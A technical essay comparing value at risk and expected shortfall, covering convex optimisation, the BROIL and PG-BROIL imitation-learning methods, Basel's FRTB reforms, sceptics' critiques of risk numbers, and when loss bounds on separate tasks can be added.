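In 1999 the usual way to calculate expected shortfall was to find the VaR and then average the losses beyond it. That is awkward for anyone trying to choose the best portfolio, because the VaR moves whenever the portfolio changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, replaced the two steps with one minimisation:

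ES_α(Z) = min over t of [ t + (expected value of max(Z − t, 0)) / (1 − α) ]

One can read t as a reserve. The bank's total cost is the reserve plus a penalty, which at the 95% level is 20 times the average amount by which losses exceed the reserve. For the trading desk, a reserve of $1 million gives a total of $24 million. Reserves of $4 million and $10 million both give $18 million, and one of $50 million gives $50 million. The lowest possible total, $18 million, is the expected shortfall, and the smallest reserve that achieves it, $4 million, is the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved the result for continuous losses and left the other cases to a later paper, but the formula works for a table like this one or a list of samples.

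The formula shows that expected shortfall is convex in the decision if the loss in each scenario is. A function is convex if its value at a blend of two choices is never higher than the same blend of its two values. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a search can't get stuck at a poor solution. A portfolio's loss in each scenario is a weighted sum of the holdings, so it is convex. The excess over t is then convex in the holdings and t together, and averaging over scenarios and minimising over t both preserve convexity. With a finite list of scenarios, minimising expected shortfall becomes a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it quickly.

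VaR has no such property. Suppose a program has sampled 100 reward functions from the posterior. The 95% VaR of a policy is the largest loss that remains after discarding the five worst. To find the policy with the lowest VaR, the program has to choose which five reward functions to discard, and there are about 75 million combinations. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) point out in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that Delage and Mannor proved in 2010 that this kind of problem is NP-hard. The program doesn't have to make this choice if it minimizes expected shortfall, which always averages the five worst losses.

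VaR is never larger than expected shortfall, so a policy with a low expected shortfall also has a low VaR, though not necessarily the lowest. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that minimising VaR, expected shortfall or variance gives the same portfolio at any confidence level from 50% upwards if losses are normally distributed and the investor's minimum required return is binding. But policy losses are seldom close to normal. They can't fall below zero, and in the nurse example the quick lift has no loss for a third of the possible weights.

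### BROIL

Brown and Niekum's 2017 method evaluates a policy that somebody else has supplied. The 2020 paper uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to find one, with a method called BROIL. The program describes a policy by how often, with later occasions discounted, it expects to take each action in each situation. Under any given reward function, the expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies. Linear constraints make the frequencies consistent with how the world responds to actions. BROIL then chooses the frequencies to maximise:

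λ × (average return over the posterior) + (1 − λ) × (average return in the worst 1−α of the posterior)

The tail gets no weight when λ = 1 and all the weight when λ = 0. The whole problem is a linear program because every part is linear or fits the formula above.

The nurse example shows the trade-off. If the robot always lifts heavy patients carefully, its average policy loss over the posterior is 0.25 and its 95% expected shortfall is about 1.39. If it instead chooses at random, lifting carefully 68% of the time and quickly otherwise, the expected shortfall falls to 0.96, the lowest possible, but the average loss rises to 0.49. Mixing helps because the two lifts fail under different reward functions, so the mixture never loses as much as either lift can alone. By this calculation, the robot always lifts carefully if λ is above about 0.65 and mixes if it is lower, though a hospital might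 object to choosing a patient's lift at random.

Brown and colleagues optimised either the return or the return minus the demonstrator's, which is positive when the robot does better than the person it learned from. The best return under each sampled reward function is a fixed number, so the linear program could subtract that and optimise policy loss instead.

Their first experiment used a prior and no demonstrations. A factory can replace a machine's parts at a known average cost or leave them alone. Leaving them alone usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal, especially for older machines. The researchers sampled 2,000 reward functions and set α at 0.99. The policy never replaced anything with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two states before it.

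In the second experiment, the robot saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator stayed on white, which suggested that red was worse but not by how much. The policy optimized for the average reward cut across the red cells. The version that measured its return against the demonstrator's avoided red when λ was small. The version that used the plain return still crossed one red cell, because some likely reward functions also penalized white cells, which favoured a shorter route. Two earlier methods, one that optimized for the worst case and one that ignored risk, produced erratic policies that sometimes failed to reach the exit quickly.

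BROIL beat both methods on average return and on the tail average. However, Brown and colleagues calculated those scores from the same posterior that BROIL had used to optimise its policy. With λ = 0, no policy can have a better tail average on those samples, so this way of scoring guaranteed part of BROIL's advantage.

The linear program is fast to solve. It took about two minutes on a laptop for a 60-by-60 grid, which has 3,600 situations. That time excludes sampling the posterior, which is slow.

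### Larger tasks

BROIL needs a finite list of situations and a known model of how actions change them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. Its method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores each run under every sampled reward function and finds the reward functions under which the policy does worst. It then makes actions that scored well more likely, giving extra weight to scores under those reward functions. With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, each reward function in the worst 5% counts six times as much as one outside it.

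In one test, a robot had to drive to a goal past patches of grey ground. Under its prior, crossing the grey ground earned 5 points on average but had a 5% chance of losing 500. The robot drove straight through with a high λ and took a long detour with a low λ. At λ = 0, it learned only from the worst few reward functions, which gave it little to learn from and could change at each step. Training became unstable, and the resulting policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both average return and the tail average.

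The best evidence for averaging the tail comes from a task in which a robot had to collect rubbish and keep out of a grey border. It learned from three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces on average and spent 0.1 steps in the border. Bayesian REX, which inferred the reward functions in the same way but optimised only their average, collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. None of the other four methods collected more than 3.4. The average reward function gave the robot about as much credit for being on white ground as for picking up rubbish, so it had little incentive to collect any. Many of the other plausible reward functions penalised white ground, and a policy that also had to do well under those could not score well by staying put.

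PG-BROIL also did best at the Atari game Boxing, where it landed 23.9 more hits than it took. No other method had a margin above 1.7. But in both tasks, Javed and colleagues reported the result for the best value of λ, and a designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose λ that way. The gain also depends on the task. When a robot arm had to reach a target in a setting that the demonstrations didn't cover, PG-BROIL spent 102.0 steps at the target and Bayesian REX spent 94.5, a small difference given how much the results varied. The benefit was clearer in a region of unknown value, where PG-BROIL spent only 1.7 steps and Bayesian REX spent 13.5.

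More recent results are less favourable. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) introduced QVIRL in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method avoids repeated planning by learning a distribution over the long-run value of each action and inferring the rewards from it. It is the first Bayesian method of its kind to learn from raw pixels. On 100 random grid worlds, they compared policies that maximised the average return with policies that maximised the average return in the worst 10% of the posterior, which is BROIL's objective with λ = 0. They made this comparison for QVIRL, an older fast method called AVRIL, and a slow sampler used as the reference. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy under the true reward gets 100.

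| Posterior from | Policy maximises | Score under the true reward | Average over the reference posterior | Worst 10% of the reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sampler | average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Reference sampler | worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | worst 10% | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
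| AVRIL | worst 10% | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the reference sampler, caution improved the tail by 2.2 points and lowered average return by 4.4. With QVIRL, it improved the tail by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error, and lowered average return by 16.8. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tail of the posterior less accurately than the mean. If so, the program guards against the wrong reward functions. AVRIL's posterior was badly overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true reward only 52% of the time. There, caution greatly improved the policy on every measure, though the cautious policy was still far worse than QVIRL's.

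The best policy under the true reward scored only −4.1 on the worst 10% of the posterior. It crossed parts of the grid that the demonstrations had not covered. These were safe, but the robot had no evidence of that. A robot that optimises the tail average will tend to avoid such places, whether or not they are dangerous.

### Basel's change of measure

The Basel Committee made a similar change for banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it rewrote its market-risk rules in the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), replacing the 99% VaR with a 97.5% expected shortfall so that capital would reflect the size of losses in the tail. It published the new standard in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019.

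Using the lower 97.5% level for expected shortfall keeps it close to the 99% VaR in ordinary conditions. If losses are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. The gap is larger when the tail is heavy. For the trading desk in the first table, the 99% VaR is $10 million and the 97.5% expected shortfall is $26 million.

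The Committee also requires a bank to calibrate its expected shortfall to a year of severe market stress, and to use longer periods for assets that take longer to sell instead of a single ten-day period for all assets. Each trading desk must pass two tests before it may use the bank's own model. One is a backtest, although expected shortfall is harder to check against outcomes than VaR. Desks without an approved model use the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators that generally requires more capital.

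Majumdar and Pavone cite the Committee's decision as a sign that coherent measures have become influential. In practice, many banks prefer the formula used in the standardised approach. UBS and the Bank of Montreal, which already operate under the FRTB, both chose that approach, as Wood reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (2026).

In the United States, the rules were still a proposal in May 2026, and regulators had set no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, calculated that in the proposal regulators had cut by 59% the extra capital for banks that use their own models (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*).

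That put pressure on Europe. Wilkes reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (2026) that the Commission planned to start work on permanent changes later in the year, to keep EU banks on an equal footing with American ones. Bautzer found in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (2026) that temporary relief granted in June had done little to encourage banks to use their own models. Wilkes reported in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (2026) that Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority was having trouble matching the American changes, which were individually minor but together gave banks more reason to use models.

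Wilkes reported in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (2026) that by November, risk managers expected US-style reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly, and only on some desks. A bank that stays with the standardised approach applies the regulators' risk weights and doesn't have to estimate its own expected shortfall.

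## The case against relying on any single risk number

VaR and expected shortfall both summarise an estimated distribution of losses. Sceptics think this estimate is least reliable in the tail, where it matters most, so a better summary would not help. They also object that when a number is used to set limits, people change their behaviour in ways that can make the number wrong.

### What a model can know about rare losses

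The options trader Nassim Taleb called VaR "charlatanism" in a 1996 interview with Derivatives Strategy, *The World According to Nassim Taleb*, arguing that nobody can scientifically estimate the risks of rare events. He compared it to an altimeter that sometimes fails, and said that a pilot who relies on it will crash, while a pilot with no altimeter will look out of the window. Philippe Jorion, who had written a textbook on VaR, criticised the interview, and Taleb replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997).

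By Taleb's account, he and Jorion agreed on many core points, but Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods and Taleb wanted to suspend it. VaR's defenders argued that it would have prevented the large losses at Orange County, California, and at Procter & Gamble. Taleb answered that both losses came from extreme leverage, which anyone can spot without statistics. If an investor holds ten dollars of assets for every dollar of capital, a 10% fall bankrupts them. He also argued that people adjust after each crisis, so the next one looks different. Bonds rallied sharply in the 1987 stock market crash, which misled traders, including Taleb, in the smaller crash of 1989.

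The ten-day 99% VaR that the Basel rules required illustrates the shortage of data. A bank with 250 days of prices has only 25 separate ten-day periods, from which it would have to estimate a loss that occurs in one period out of a hundred. Danielsson (2000), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, calls this "clearly an impossible task". Most banks instead multiplied the one-day VaR by the square root of ten, about 3.2. That is correct if daily returns are independent and normal with constant volatility, but actual returns don't meet these conditions. Danielsson considered a multiplier of 1.5 or 6 just as plausible.

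VaR's defenders concede part of this. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, cites Deutsche Bank's report that it needed €13,611 million of capital to survive a year with 99.98% confidence, which allows for one failure in 5,000 years. Jorion thought the figure was accurate to within several billion euros at best.

For a learned policy, the tail can depend even more on assumptions. In the nurse example, the quick lift's 95% VaR of 2.775 came from a uniform prior over w, the penalty per jolt. If the designers had instead used a prior proportional to 1 − w, which makes high values of w less likely, the 95% VaR would have been about 1.99. Both priors fit the demonstrations equally well, and additional demonstrations of ordinary lifts would not show which figure is right.

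### When the number sets limits

Danielsson's second argument is that measuring market risk can change it, because traders who act on a risk forecast move prices. A weather forecast, by contrast, has no effect on the weather. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship breaks down when policymakers use it, and Danielsson derives a corollary: "A risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose."

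Suppose a desk is at its VaR limit and its VaR is proportional to volatility. When Russia defaulted in 1998, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40. To get back within its limit, the desk would have to sell 60% of its position. If other banks have similar models and limits, they all sell together, which pushes prices down and volatility up. In calm times the process runs in reverse, and a fall in volatility from 40 to 16 lets the desk hold two and a half times as much.

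Danielsson blames VaR limits for making the 1998 crisis worse, but the capital rule itself probably contributed little. Under that rule, capital usually depended on a sixty-day average of VaR, which moves slowly. Banks' own daily limits are a more likely cause. Danielsson also points out that a similar spiral occurred in 1987 without any such regulation.

Britain's Financial Services Authority took up both objections in *The Turner Review* (2009), its report on the financial crisis. From about 2003, many banks increased their assets much faster than their capital, but their VaR relative to equity did not rise in the same way. VaR measures still indicated low risk in spring 2007. One bank in the review held market-risk capital equal to 0.1% of its trading assets that year, so a 0.1% fall in their value would have used it up. Three others held between 0.4% and 1.1%.

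The review attributes part of the problem to short data periods and the assumption of normally distributed returns, both of which banks can correct. But it also questions whether past prices can ever give reliable probabilities for future ones. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and the review suggests that markets may involve uncertainty in this sense. The RiskMetrics Group (2009), which sold VaR systems, replied that some of the regulator's reasons for rejecting VaR were wrong, and defended it as a measure of short-term risk.

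The feedback from risk measurement to prices has no close parallel in policy loss, because a nurse's preferences don't change when an engineer calculates a bound on the robot's policy loss. Taleb's altimeter analogy is more relevant, since a hospital that trusts a low bound may use the robot more and supervise it less.

### What the sceptics would use instead

Taleb wanted risk managers to list crisis scenarios and the loss in each, without probabilities. For example, a stress test of this kind might report that the firm will lose $150,000 if two securities reach certain prices. *The Turner Review* recommends stress tests that go beyond anything the model considers probable and that include the effects of other banks reacting to the same shock. It says that mathematics cannot determine how severe a test should be.

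A leverage ratio limits a bank's total assets relative to its capital, regardless of their modeled risk. Canada's limit was 20 to 1, at which a 5% fall in assets wipes out the capital. *The Turner Review* gives two reasons for such a limit. Assets that seem safe because they are easy to sell may become unsellable in a crisis, and the damage then depends on how much the bank holds. Banks may also gradually persuade regulators to accept lenient models. The review proposed the ratio as a backstop to risk-based capital rules. Danielsson went further and argued that if regulators wanted a minimum capital requirement at all, a crude ratio was the only feasible kind.

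A crude ratio is weak because it treats safe and risky assets alike. *The Turner Review* itself observes that the 1988 Basel rules required the same capital for every mortgage, which made the riskier ones more attractive.

Position limits are simpler still. Taleb recalled that firms that cleared options trades used to count the options a trader had sold, and phoned to ask for a reduction if the number made them nervous. When they switched to statistical monitoring, traders built up huge positions that, in his view, helped accelerate the 1987 crash.

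Haldane and Madouros (2012) give a general argument for rules like these in *The dog and the frisbee*. A complex model has many parameters, and with little data it fits noise instead of a real pattern. They cite a comparison in which Markowitz's method, which chooses portfolio weights using estimates of risk and return, needed more than 3,000 months of data (about 250 years) to do better than dividing money equally among all available assets.

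Research at the Bank of England gives this argument some support. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014) reports that simple indicators often predicted which banks would fail in the crisis better than more complex metrics. In a later version, Aikman and colleagues give leverage and the ratio of loans to deposits as examples. But identifying the weaker banks doesn't establish how much capital any of them needs. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge that simple rules depend on the judgement of people with long experience, and nobody has long experience with a new kind of robot.

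### The defence of measurement

Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, argues that critics often blame risk managers for losses from risks that somebody chose to take. His example is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that lost more than 70% of its capital in 1998. Suppose its partners had known that their trades had a 99% chance of gaining 25% over the year and a 1% chance of losing 70%, and had taken the gamble for its expected return of 24.05%. If the fund then lost 70%, they would still have measured the risk perfectly. The board and top management are responsible for deciding whether to take such a risk.

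Now suppose that the true chance of the loss was 25%, which would cut the expected return to 1.25%. The loss is 25 times as likely under this second probability as under the first, so Stulz goes too far when he contends that we can learn nothing from the loss alone about which probability was right. Four earlier years without such a loss would favour the first probability by a factor of only about three. One disaster should considerably lower confidence in the model, though it doesn't prove that the model was wrong.

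Jorion defends VaR partly by pointing to differences between banks. In 2007 Goldman Sachs lost more than its VaR on 10 days, against an expected 13, while UBS did so on 29 days, against an expected 3. In December 2006 Goldman had noticed its mortgage desk losing more than its VaR several days in a row, investigated and cut its exposure. So VaR was useful as a warning to a bank that acted on it. The designers of a learned policy rarely get such a warning, because they don't observe its losses.

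Jorion also argues that stress tests need much of the same machinery as VaR. Stress tests avoid errors in estimating probabilities, but they still require a model of how each position responds to market changes. UBS treated its top-rated mortgage securities as if they were ordinary top-rated corporate bonds. A stress test based on that assumption could also have missed the danger, however severe the scenario.

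Without an agreed model, decisions depend more on who wins the argument. Stulz asks why a firm would pay for a stress test of falling house prices if its property experts thought a fall unlikely. He warns that office politics can easily influence subjective forecasts. Jan-Peter Onstwedder, a risk manager quoted in VoxEU's *Appropriate use of risk models*, accepted that the models had faults but needed something practical and objective to set limits with, and asked critics to offer an alternative.

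The two sides are closer than the language of the 1997 exchange suggests. Stulz wants banks to prepare for credible crisis scenarios, even those they consider very unlikely, and Jorion wants more stress tests. Danielsson accepts risk models for internal use, and in *Blame the models* (2008) he still considered them useful for frequent small losses. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a modelled number should determine capital and limits.

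### The same disagreement over AI

A designer who distrusts the posterior can keep the set of reward functions that fit the demonstrations and ignore their probabilities. In the nurse example, w can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. With heavy patients, the careful lift loses at most 1.5 and the quick lift at most 3. A robot that randomly chooses the careful lift two thirds of the time loses at most 1 on average, and no other choice has a lower maximum. This is almost the same mixture as the one that minimises expected shortfall. But the limit of 1 depends on where the set ends, so the designer must still judge which reward functions are possible. If the nurse sometimes errs and w is really 0.4, the mixture loses 1.6.

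Staged deployment resembles a position limit. A hospital might let the robot lift ten heavy patients, with a nurse watching, before allowing more. If the loss from each lift is at most 3, the total loss is at most 30, whatever the probabilities. But the hospital learns from this stage only if the nurse judges the lifts, because poor lifts may otherwise look the same as good ones.

Other researchers do want numerical estimates of AI risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, address harms to society, such as cyberattacks, rather than policy loss. They propose laying out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimating the probability and severity of each. They argue that estimates made without scenarios leave out risks, and that decision-makers need estimates as well as scenarios to weigh risks against benefits.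 They object that AI developers mostly measure what their models can do, which is an input to a risk estimate but gives little information about how likely harm is.

Touzet and colleagues also warn against treating the steps as independent. A harm that requires three failures, each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of 0.1% if the failures are independent but 10% if one cause produces all three.

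They want AI risk management to combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, as the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors they surveyed all do. They concede that current models are too opaque for strong guarantees and call for research on systems that engineers can prove safe. Under their governance scheme, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with limits fixed in advance.

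This proposal includes the scenarios Taleb asked for but adds the probabilities he wanted to leave out. There is little historical data on AI harms, so many of the probabilities would have to come from experts. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured methods for collecting expert judgements and checking their calibration, which may reduce the office politics Stulz describes. But the estimates would help decide whether a developer may deploy a system, and the sceptics' second objection is to giving a number that kind of authority.

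Supporters of the quantile, supporters of the tail average and the sceptics disagree on five questions of fact:

- Can designers add up bounds on separate tasks to get a valid bound on all of them together?
- How much policy loss lies beyond the bound?
- Does the model behind the bound include the demonstrator's true reward function?
- Can anyone check a bound against outcomes when the true policy loss usually stays hidden?
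- Does a bound become less reliable once it decides which policies people deploy?

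## Can bounds on separate tasks be added up?

Suppose a hospital has two robots. One learned from a nurse how to lift patients, and the other learned from a surgeon how to lay out instruments. According to each robot's posterior, its policy has a 96% chance of being the best one and a 4% chance of a loss of 100, so its 95% VaR is 0. The hospital wants a bound on the total loss, and the obvious way to get one is to add the two zeros.

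If the two posteriors are independent, the chance that both policies are right is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. This is below 95%, so the pair's VaR is 100. With ten such robots, the chance of at most one loss is 94.2%, also below 95%, so the VaR is 200.

Unlike value at risk, expected shortfall is subadditive, so the sum of the separate figures is a valid bound for the pair. Each robot has a 95% expected shortfall of 80, because the worst 5% of cases consist of four percentage points with a loss of 100 and one with a loss of 0. For the pair, both policies are wrong in 0.16% of cases and exactly one is wrong in 7.68%. The worst 5% therefore consist of 0.16 points at 200 and 4.84 points at 100, which average 103.2. This is below the sum of the separate figures, 160.

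The results also depend on how the losses are related:

| Relation between the losses | VaR, two robots | Expected shortfall, two robots | VaR, ten robots | Expected shortfall, ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 103.2 | 200 | 213.4 |
| Always occur together | 0 | 160 | 0 | 800 |
| Never occur together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *Sum of the separate figures* | 0 | 160 | 0 | 800 |

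Adding losses also requires a common unit, which for banks is dollars. Two robots that learned from the same nurse can share one normalised reward. If one learned from a nurse and the other from a surgeon, the demonstrations don't show how many of the nurse's units equal one of the surgeon's, so someone has to choose a conversion rate before adding the losses.

### When VaR adds up in finance

Assets that usually move little but occasionally crash produce the same effect. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two assets whose returns are normal with a standard deviation of 1, except that each has an independent 0.9% chance of losing a further 10. The 99% VaR of each asset is 3.1, because a crash is slightly too rare to affect it much. The chance that at least one of the two crashes is about 1.8%, so the VaR of the pair is 9.8,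 well above the 6.2 obtained by adding the separate VaRs.

Daníelsson criticizes VaR on other grounds but defends it on subadditivity. *Subadditivity Re–Examined* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications. Its proof covers assets whose joint losses have power-law tails, meaning that the chance of a loss above x shrinks roughly like x to the power −a. The tail index a must be above 1, which makes the average loss finite. The assets can depend on each other in almost any way, but the result holds only far enough into the tail.

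It works because, when two such losses are independent, a very large total almost always comes from a single very large loss. Holding two assets instead of one doubles the chance of such a loss. With a tail index of 3, this raises the VaR by about 26%, whereas adding the two VaRs would double it. With an index below 1, the VaR would more than double. The 2005 paper puts the index for most financial assets between 3 and 5.

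The proof is about true distributions, but banks work from samples. Daníelsson and colleagues simulated pairs of correlated assets with a tail index of 3 and took the 99% VaR directly from the sorted losses. The VaR of the pair exceeded the sum of the separate VaRs in 7.8% of ten million trials with 300 observations, in 1.8% with 1,000, and in none with 10,000. In a sample of 300, the 99% VaR depends on the three or four largest losses, so chance has a large effect. For independent assets with a tail index of 2 and samples of 1,000, fitting a smooth power-law curve to the tail reduced the number of trials in which the pair's VaR exceeded the sum from 926 to 4 in 100,000.

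They also tested 49,141 pairs of shares from the S&P 500, with 5,000 daily returns for each share. Using sorted losses, they found no violations at the 99% level, 12 at 99.5% and 410 at 99.9%. This strongly supports adding the VaRs of ordinary shares at the levels banks normally use.

The 2005 paper names exceptions, including currencies with a fixed exchange rate that a government occasionally devalues, and risky bonds that pay a steady income until they default. In one of its simulations, each of two independent assets had a 0.5% chance of a large fall, so the chance that at least one fell was almost exactly 1%. At the 99% level, value at risk violated subadditivity in 25% of samples with 1,000 observations and in 43.8% of samples with a million. More data did not remove the violations because they came from the distribution. There were no violations at the 95% level, which corresponds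 to a 5% chance of a larger loss, far from the 1% chance that at least one asset fell.

VaR can also fail to add up because of an unusual relation between the losses, even when each loss is ordinary on its own. Actuarial Review's *In Praise of Value at Risk* constructs an example from 10,000 simulated years for each of two insurance portfolios. It takes the worst 100 years of each and pairs the largest loss in one group with the smallest in the other, the second largest with the second smallest, and so on. Each of the 100 totals is then at least as large as the sum of the two 99% VaRs, and normally larger. The column calls this "a circus trick" because the pairing has to be designed for one particular level and makes the tail thinner at higher levels.

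### Which case policy loss resembles

Normalising the reward limits how large policy loss can be, so its average can't be infinite. But a loss with an upper limit has no power-law tail, so the proof by Daníelsson and colleagues doesn't apply to it. The limit alone doesn't guarantee that bounds add up, because they don't in the hospital example, where no robot can lose more than 100.

A policy loss can look much like the loss on a risky bond. Suppose a demonstrator always walks around a red patch of floor. The patch may be dangerous, or the demonstrator may prefer the view from the other side. If the posterior gives a 96% probability to the preference for the view, a robot that crosses the patch will probably lose nothing but has a 4% chance of losing a great deal. Any posterior with a few distinct explanations can produce this pattern.

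A smooth posterior can produce it too, because one policy is often the best for a whole range of reward functions. In the earlier nurse example, lifting a heavy patient quickly has zero loss as long as w, the penalty per jolt, is below two thirds. Designers will usually deploy a policy that is best under the most probable reward function, so the loss may be exactly zero across much of the posterior.

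This doesn't always cause trouble. Suppose two wards have heavy patients like those in the nurse example, and one ward's robot lifts quickly while the other's lifts carefully. Their 95% VaRs are 2.775 and 1.275, which add up to 4.05. The VaR of the total loss is only 2.775, because one of the two lifts is best for any value of w, so the robots can't both be wrong. Adding is safe here because each robot has a large chance of being wrong, two thirds for the quick lift and one third for the careful one, so both VaRs include the loss from an error.

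The sum of the VaRs is too low when each chance of error is below 5% but the combined chance is above it. More demonstrations can cause this, because a policy's chance of error falls as evidence accumulates in its favour, and its VaR drops to zero once that chance reaches 5%. For ten independent robots like those in the hospital, the VaRs then add up to zero, which is too low until each robot's chance of error falls to about 0.5%.

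The actuaries' trick is also less contrived for policies than for insurance. The weights on jolts and minutes add up to one, so if the nurse's true weight on jolts is higher than the robots' estimate, the true weight on minutes must be lower. A robot that hurries does badly if jolts matter more than estimated, and a robot that moves slowly does badly if minutes do, even though both learned from the same person. Because the two robots can't both have a large loss, if each has a 4% chance of one, the chance that either does is 8%.

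Small samples, such as Brown and Niekum's 495 reward functions, could add to the problem. The curve-fitting remedy would be hard to justify here because it assumes a power-law tail.

### Copies of one policy

Now suppose the hospital buys ten copies of the lifting robot. If the policy is wrong about what the nurse wants, all ten copies are wrong in the same way. At any level, the VaR of the ten is exactly ten times the VaR of one. The VaR of the ten is 0 at 95% and 1,000 at 97%. This follows because VaR satisfies the axiom that Majumdar and Pavone add for costs that always rise and fall together.

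So adding the VaRs of identical copies is valid, but the result can still mislead a buyer. Ten copies have a VaR of 0 and ten independent robots have a VaR of 200, so the copies are safer by that measure. However, the copies have a 4% chance of losing 1,000 together, while the independent robots have practically no chance of losing that much. Expected shortfall ranks the independent robots as safer, at 213.4 compared with 800 for the copies.

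The distinction matters more for policies than for most machines. If one robot's motor wears out, the others keep working, and the hospital can plan for a certain number of breakdowns. But a mistaken reward function affects every copy of the policy from the first day, so buying more copies doesn't protect against it.

### Getting a valid total

If all the tasks share a posterior, the program can bound the total loss directly instead of adding separate bounds. For each sampled reward function, it can add up the losses on all the tasks, then take the quantile of these totals across the samples. This accounts for errors that occur together and errors that exclude each other. If the demonstrators are different and their posteriors are independent, the program can combine random samples from each posterior in the same way.

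When the designer knows the distribution of losses on each task but not how the losses are related, the standard fix is to raise the confidence level of each bound before adding them. For m tasks and an overall level α, the designer bounds each task at level 1 − (1 − α)/m. With two tasks and an overall level of 95%, each bound must hold with probability at least 97.5%. Each bound then fails with probability at most 2.5%, so the chance that either fails is at most 5%, however the losses are related. If neither fails, the total loss is at most the sum of the bounds.

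In *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017) prove a more general version that lets the designer divide the 5% among the tasks in any way. The division can greatly affect the total. In the hospital example, the 97.5% VaR of each robot is 100, so an equal split gives a total of 200, twice the true figure for independent robots. If one robot gets 4 percentage points and the other gets 1, their VaRs are 0 and 100, which add up to exactly the true figure.

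With ten robots, an equal split gives 1,000, five times the true VaR of 200. The best unequal split gives 900, because the 5% budget can cover only one robot's 4% chance of error. Adding the ten expected shortfalls gives 800. This is also a valid bound on VaR, since VaR never exceeds expected shortfall.

*Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (Blanchet, Lam and colleagues, 2020) connects the two approaches. The method ignores a slice of each task's worst cases, averages the losses in the next slice, and adds up these averages across tasks. The overall error budget limits the sizes of the slices. The result becomes the sum of stricter VaRs when the averaged slices shrink to nothing, and the sum of expected shortfalls when no cases are ignored. The designer can choose the slice sizes that give the lowest total. For two tasks, Blanchet and colleagues prove that this total is the tightest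 possible bound when nobody knows how the losses are related.

For the ten robots, the best combination is the plain sum of expected shortfalls, 800. This bound is far above 200 mainly because it allows for the robots' losses to be related. For example, suppose there is a 5.7% chance that something goes wrong, and that it always affects seven of the ten robots, with each robot equally likely to be among them. Each robot still has a 4% chance of a loss, but the VaR of the total is 700.

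The stricter levels also require more samples. For ten tasks, the level for each rises to 99.5%, and the minimum number of independent samples rises from 59 to 598. Brown and Niekum's 495 samples would not be enough even if they were independent. But the stricter bounds all hold at once with a probability of at least 95%, which is useful even when the losses have no common unit.

How much this repair loosens the bounds depends on the shape of the tail. When Lobo and colleagues split the permitted error among states in this way, their limit on the lost return grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of states, provided that the posterior is close to normal. For example, splitting a 5% risk evenly among 50 states leaves 0.1% for each, which raises the normal quantile from 1.64 standard deviations to 3.09. In the hospital example, however, going from 5% to 2.5% raises each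 robot's bound from 0 to 100.

The same mathematics shows how splitting a risk can hide it from VaR. A firm with an 8% chance of losing 100 has a 95% VaR of 100. If it sets up two subsidiaries and each bears the loss in half of the bad cases, each has a 4% chance of a loss and a VaR of 0. Embrechts and colleagues prove that splitting the tail in this way gives the lowest possible sum of VaRs. A developer who certified a policy separately for each type of patient could accidentally hide a risk in the same way.

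### Adding up over time

Multiplying a one-day VaR by the square root of ten to get a ten-day VaR assumes that good and bad days partly cancel out. A policy's losses from a mistaken reward function don't cancel out, because the mistake is the same every day. If the robot treats similar patients for ten weeks and later weeks count as much as earlier ones, its loss and its VaR are both ten times the weekly figures.

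Chance events during a task cause the inconsistency over time that Majumdar and Pavone describe. They also make it hard to find the policy with the lowest VaR or expected shortfall, because ordinary dynamic programming relies on properties of averages that these measures lack. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and chooses the best action at each point.

One popular remedy tracks a risk level that changes at every step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method can give the wrong answer for expected shortfall, however finely the program divides the risk levels. Several published papers had claimed that the method finds the best policy.

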